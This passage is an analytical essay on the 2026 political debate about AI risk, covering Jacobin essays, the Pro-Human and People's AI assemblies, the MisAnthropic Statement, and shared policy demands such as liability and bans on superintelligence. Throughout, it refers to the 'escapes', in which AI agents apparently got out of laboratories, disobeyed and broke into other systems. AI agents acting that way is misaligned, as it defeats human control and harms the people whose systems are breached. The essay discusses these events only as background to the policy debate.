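Liability could encourage companies to do that training, so the critics' remedy may help with the problem they set aside. But Amba Kak of AI Now argued in August that people "cannot be relying on fines" or lawsuits after the harm has happened, and called for rules aimed at the business model. She was speaking in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), after Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion over accusations that it had designed addictive products that harmed children. The same reasoning applies to an agent in a health insurance portal, since compensation doesn't make leaked medical records private again.

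### Hype, danger or both

The September events also started an argument on the American left, where many people had adopted the critics' views. The socialist magazine Jacobin published opposing essays on consecutive days. In one, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour wrote that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

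Investors didn't react that way at first. Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings. Anthropic's successful stock offering two months later suggests that the alarm did the company no lasting damage, but doesn't show that it helped. Coxon is also an awkward example for Seymour, since he gave up his job and accused both of his former employers of recklessness. Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing that "this is not a marketing stunt".

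Leigh Phillips replied to the skeptics the next day. Phillips accepts that the industry has exaggerated before, with cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's "metaverse", and that people have predicted many disasters that never came. But Phillips argues that a wolf does eventually come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, and that false alarms are dangerous because they make people ignore a true one. Phillips thinks people now too often invoke criti-hype, a charge Raji and colleagues had made against other critics, instead of looking at the evidence.

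Phillips cites people with no obvious interest in selling AI, such as independent academics, whistleblowers and regulators. One is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of danger to the systems that banks depend on. These examples counter the claim that only the industry is worried. But a banking crisis caused by AI-assisted hackers would not involve misaligned AI, so Bailey's warning supports Coxon less than it supports Phillips's broader point that AI could be very dangerous even if extinction is unlikely.

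Phillips doesn't ask the left to trust the companies, and Jacobin's editors captioned the essay with a call for organized labor and state regulation to confront AI's dangers without dismissing whistleblowers as "tech bros". A week later, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argued that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged armies and health services to use it before it is ready, and has made users more likely to believe its mistakes. Phillips could agree with all of that, because an unreliable system in a hospital and a capable one that escapes from a laboratory are separate problems, and the same company can cause both.

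Émile Torres, who wrote the TESCREAL paper with Gebru, combines the two fears. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies" without the people's consent. The race is tyrannical because a few companies decide for everyone what risks to take, and this objection holds even if extinction is unlikely. Similarly, a company that wants to build a dam above a town needs the townspeople's permission even if the dam will probably hold.

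*If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, from the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, relies even less on predictions. It starts from the executives' own statements, much as Lazar, Howard and Narayanan did in 2023. The magazine objects to giving "ruthless private companies" so much power "whether or not" AI leads to extinction, and it accepts that AI could cause other catastrophes. Its editor, Nathan Robinson, had asked in September how AI could possibly kill everyone, Phillips reports, but the objection to the companies' control doesn't depend on the answer.

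Franzen, a journalist at VentureBeat, is less worried about AI killing humanity than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". That worry follows from the argument that alignment is easy. Torres and Current Affairs are similarly suspicious of the AI companies, but they don't treat the machines as safe.

The split is smaller than it may look. Seymour, Phillips and Marcetic are political writers rather than researchers in the fairness and accountability tradition. Torres supported a moratorium on AI research before the escapes. Gebru, Whittaker and AI Now's researchers kept their long-held positions, and the escapes gave them a new example of corporate irresponsibility. The disagreement is mostly among people who had found the critics persuasive and then had to decide whether that meant dismissing Coxon.

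### Two assemblies

Two public meetings, five weeks apart, brought together different opponents of the AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15 to persuade Congress to restrain AI faster. It billed Senator Bernie Sanders alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). In March the institute had published 33 principles for this movement, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that people should keep their liberty.

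The AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a pro-labor media organization, hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York on October 19. The speakers included the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, the former competition regulator Lina Khan, and the writers Naomi Klein, Arundhati Roy and Karen Hao. Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI is not inevitable and backed a large expansion of New York's moratorium on data centers, according to press reports that AI Now collected. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Klein described opposition to AI as "a resistance to oligarch power".

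The Washington meeting could include both Sanders and Bannon because it was about keeping humans in control of machines, and the two did not have to agree on which humans should be in charge. The New York meeting was about who should be in charge, which gave it a clearer political program but a narrower range of allies. A conservative who fears superintelligence but likes private enterprise would have felt out of place there.

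In the same interview, Klein's co-author Astra Taylor called the borrowing behind the AI boom "circular" and compared the danger to the mortgage crisis that led to the crash of 2008. Her warning is most convincing if AI earns much less than investors expect, while Coxon's depends on AI becoming far more capable. Both warnings can be reasons to stop building data centers, but events that confirmed one would probably make the other look less urgent.

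### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November, just before Anthropic's stock offering, unlikely allies signed "The MisAnthropic Statement". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 extinction statement, helped to gather signatures. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that Torres signed it, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement to develop AI as fast as possible and whom Torres has long opposed. Other signers included Gary Marcus, a researcher who doubts that language models can lead to superintelligence, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI.

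The signers complained that Anthropic is hurrying to be the first company with self-improving AI, although it warns that such AI is a threat to human control and a way for a few people to gain power. They accused the company of using talk of safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that suit it.

This wording mentions both power concentration and loss of control in one sentence, but it attributes both warnings to Anthropic, so a signer only had to think that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its words. Marcus and Hendrycks could both call the company hypocritical even if Marcus doubted that superintelligence was near and Hendrycks feared it. Verdon, by contrast, worries that Anthropic will use regulation to restrict its competitors, so he and Hendrycks would probably disagree about almost any law that followed from the statement.

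Hendrycks said that many AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but didn't dare to sign because they might lose future funding or their relationships with Anthropic. In his view, Anthropic has "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable". Whittaker had made much the same argument about universities and technology companies in 2021. Hendrycks didn't name the groups, so nobody else can check how many there were. Others declined to sign for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open-weight models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong.

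### Demands they can share

People who disagree about misalignment can still want the same law, often for different reasons:

| Demand | Reason for someone who dismisses misalignment | Reason for someone who fears it |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies pay when their agents break into other people's systems | Companies couldn't blame the software | Companies would train and contain their agents more carefully |
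| Have outsiders inspect security at AI companies | Companies can't be trusted to police themselves | An agent that gets out may be hard to stop |
| Limit new data centers | They raise electricity bills and pollute | They supply computing power for stronger models |
| Restrict face recognition and surveillance pricing | These practices harm people now | No special reason, but no reason to object either |
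| Make developers wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Little, and it may protect the companies in the lead | It gives people time to test the new model |
| Ban superintelligence | Little, if superintelligence is a fantasy | Nobody knows how to control it |

The first two demands are the most promising because the escapes support them whatever caused the agents to disobey. People could still disagree about the details. Someone who fears misalignment would want the inspectors to examine how a model behaves as well as how securely it is contained, and a critic might regard studying its behavior as paying for the companies' research.

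Waiting periods, which Amodei proposed in November, are harder to agree on because they make sense only if the next model might be dangerous in a way that testing could reveal. Scott's objection is also strongest here, since the companies know the most about their unreleased models and would have a large influence on what counts as "much stronger". Public inspectors with their own computing power could reduce that influence. Scott is just as suspicious of the opposite policy, wider use of open-weight models, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations called for in July. He thinks it would embed the industry's products even more deeply in everyday life.

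Of the proposals, a ban divides people most sharply. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety system, Phillips reports. The bill would also direct the government to seek international treaties. People who share Coxon's fears would not see liability as a substitute for a ban, because nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

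The technology journalist Paris Marx takes the opposite view in *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (Goodman, 2026). Marx sees "a mix of science fiction and delusion" that distracts from real harm. If superintelligence can't exist, a law against it would protect nobody and would lend official support to the companies' boasts.

But critics who call superintelligence a sales pitch could support the bill without believing in the danger it describes. Banning superintelligence would make it harder for companies to raise money by promising to build it, and the pause on advanced research would stop an expansion that many critics oppose on other grounds. Torres, who believes in the danger and distrusts the companies, could also support the bill.

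Enforcement would raise the critics' older worry about the state. Somebody would have to decide which systems are too intelligent, inspect data centers and perhaps monitor what researchers do with large numbers of chips. In the United States, the federal government would probably do this, and it had already punished Anthropic after the company tried to limit its model's use for mass surveillance. Sanders and Bannon may both want humans to stay in control of AI, but they would be unlikely to choose the same officials to enforce it.
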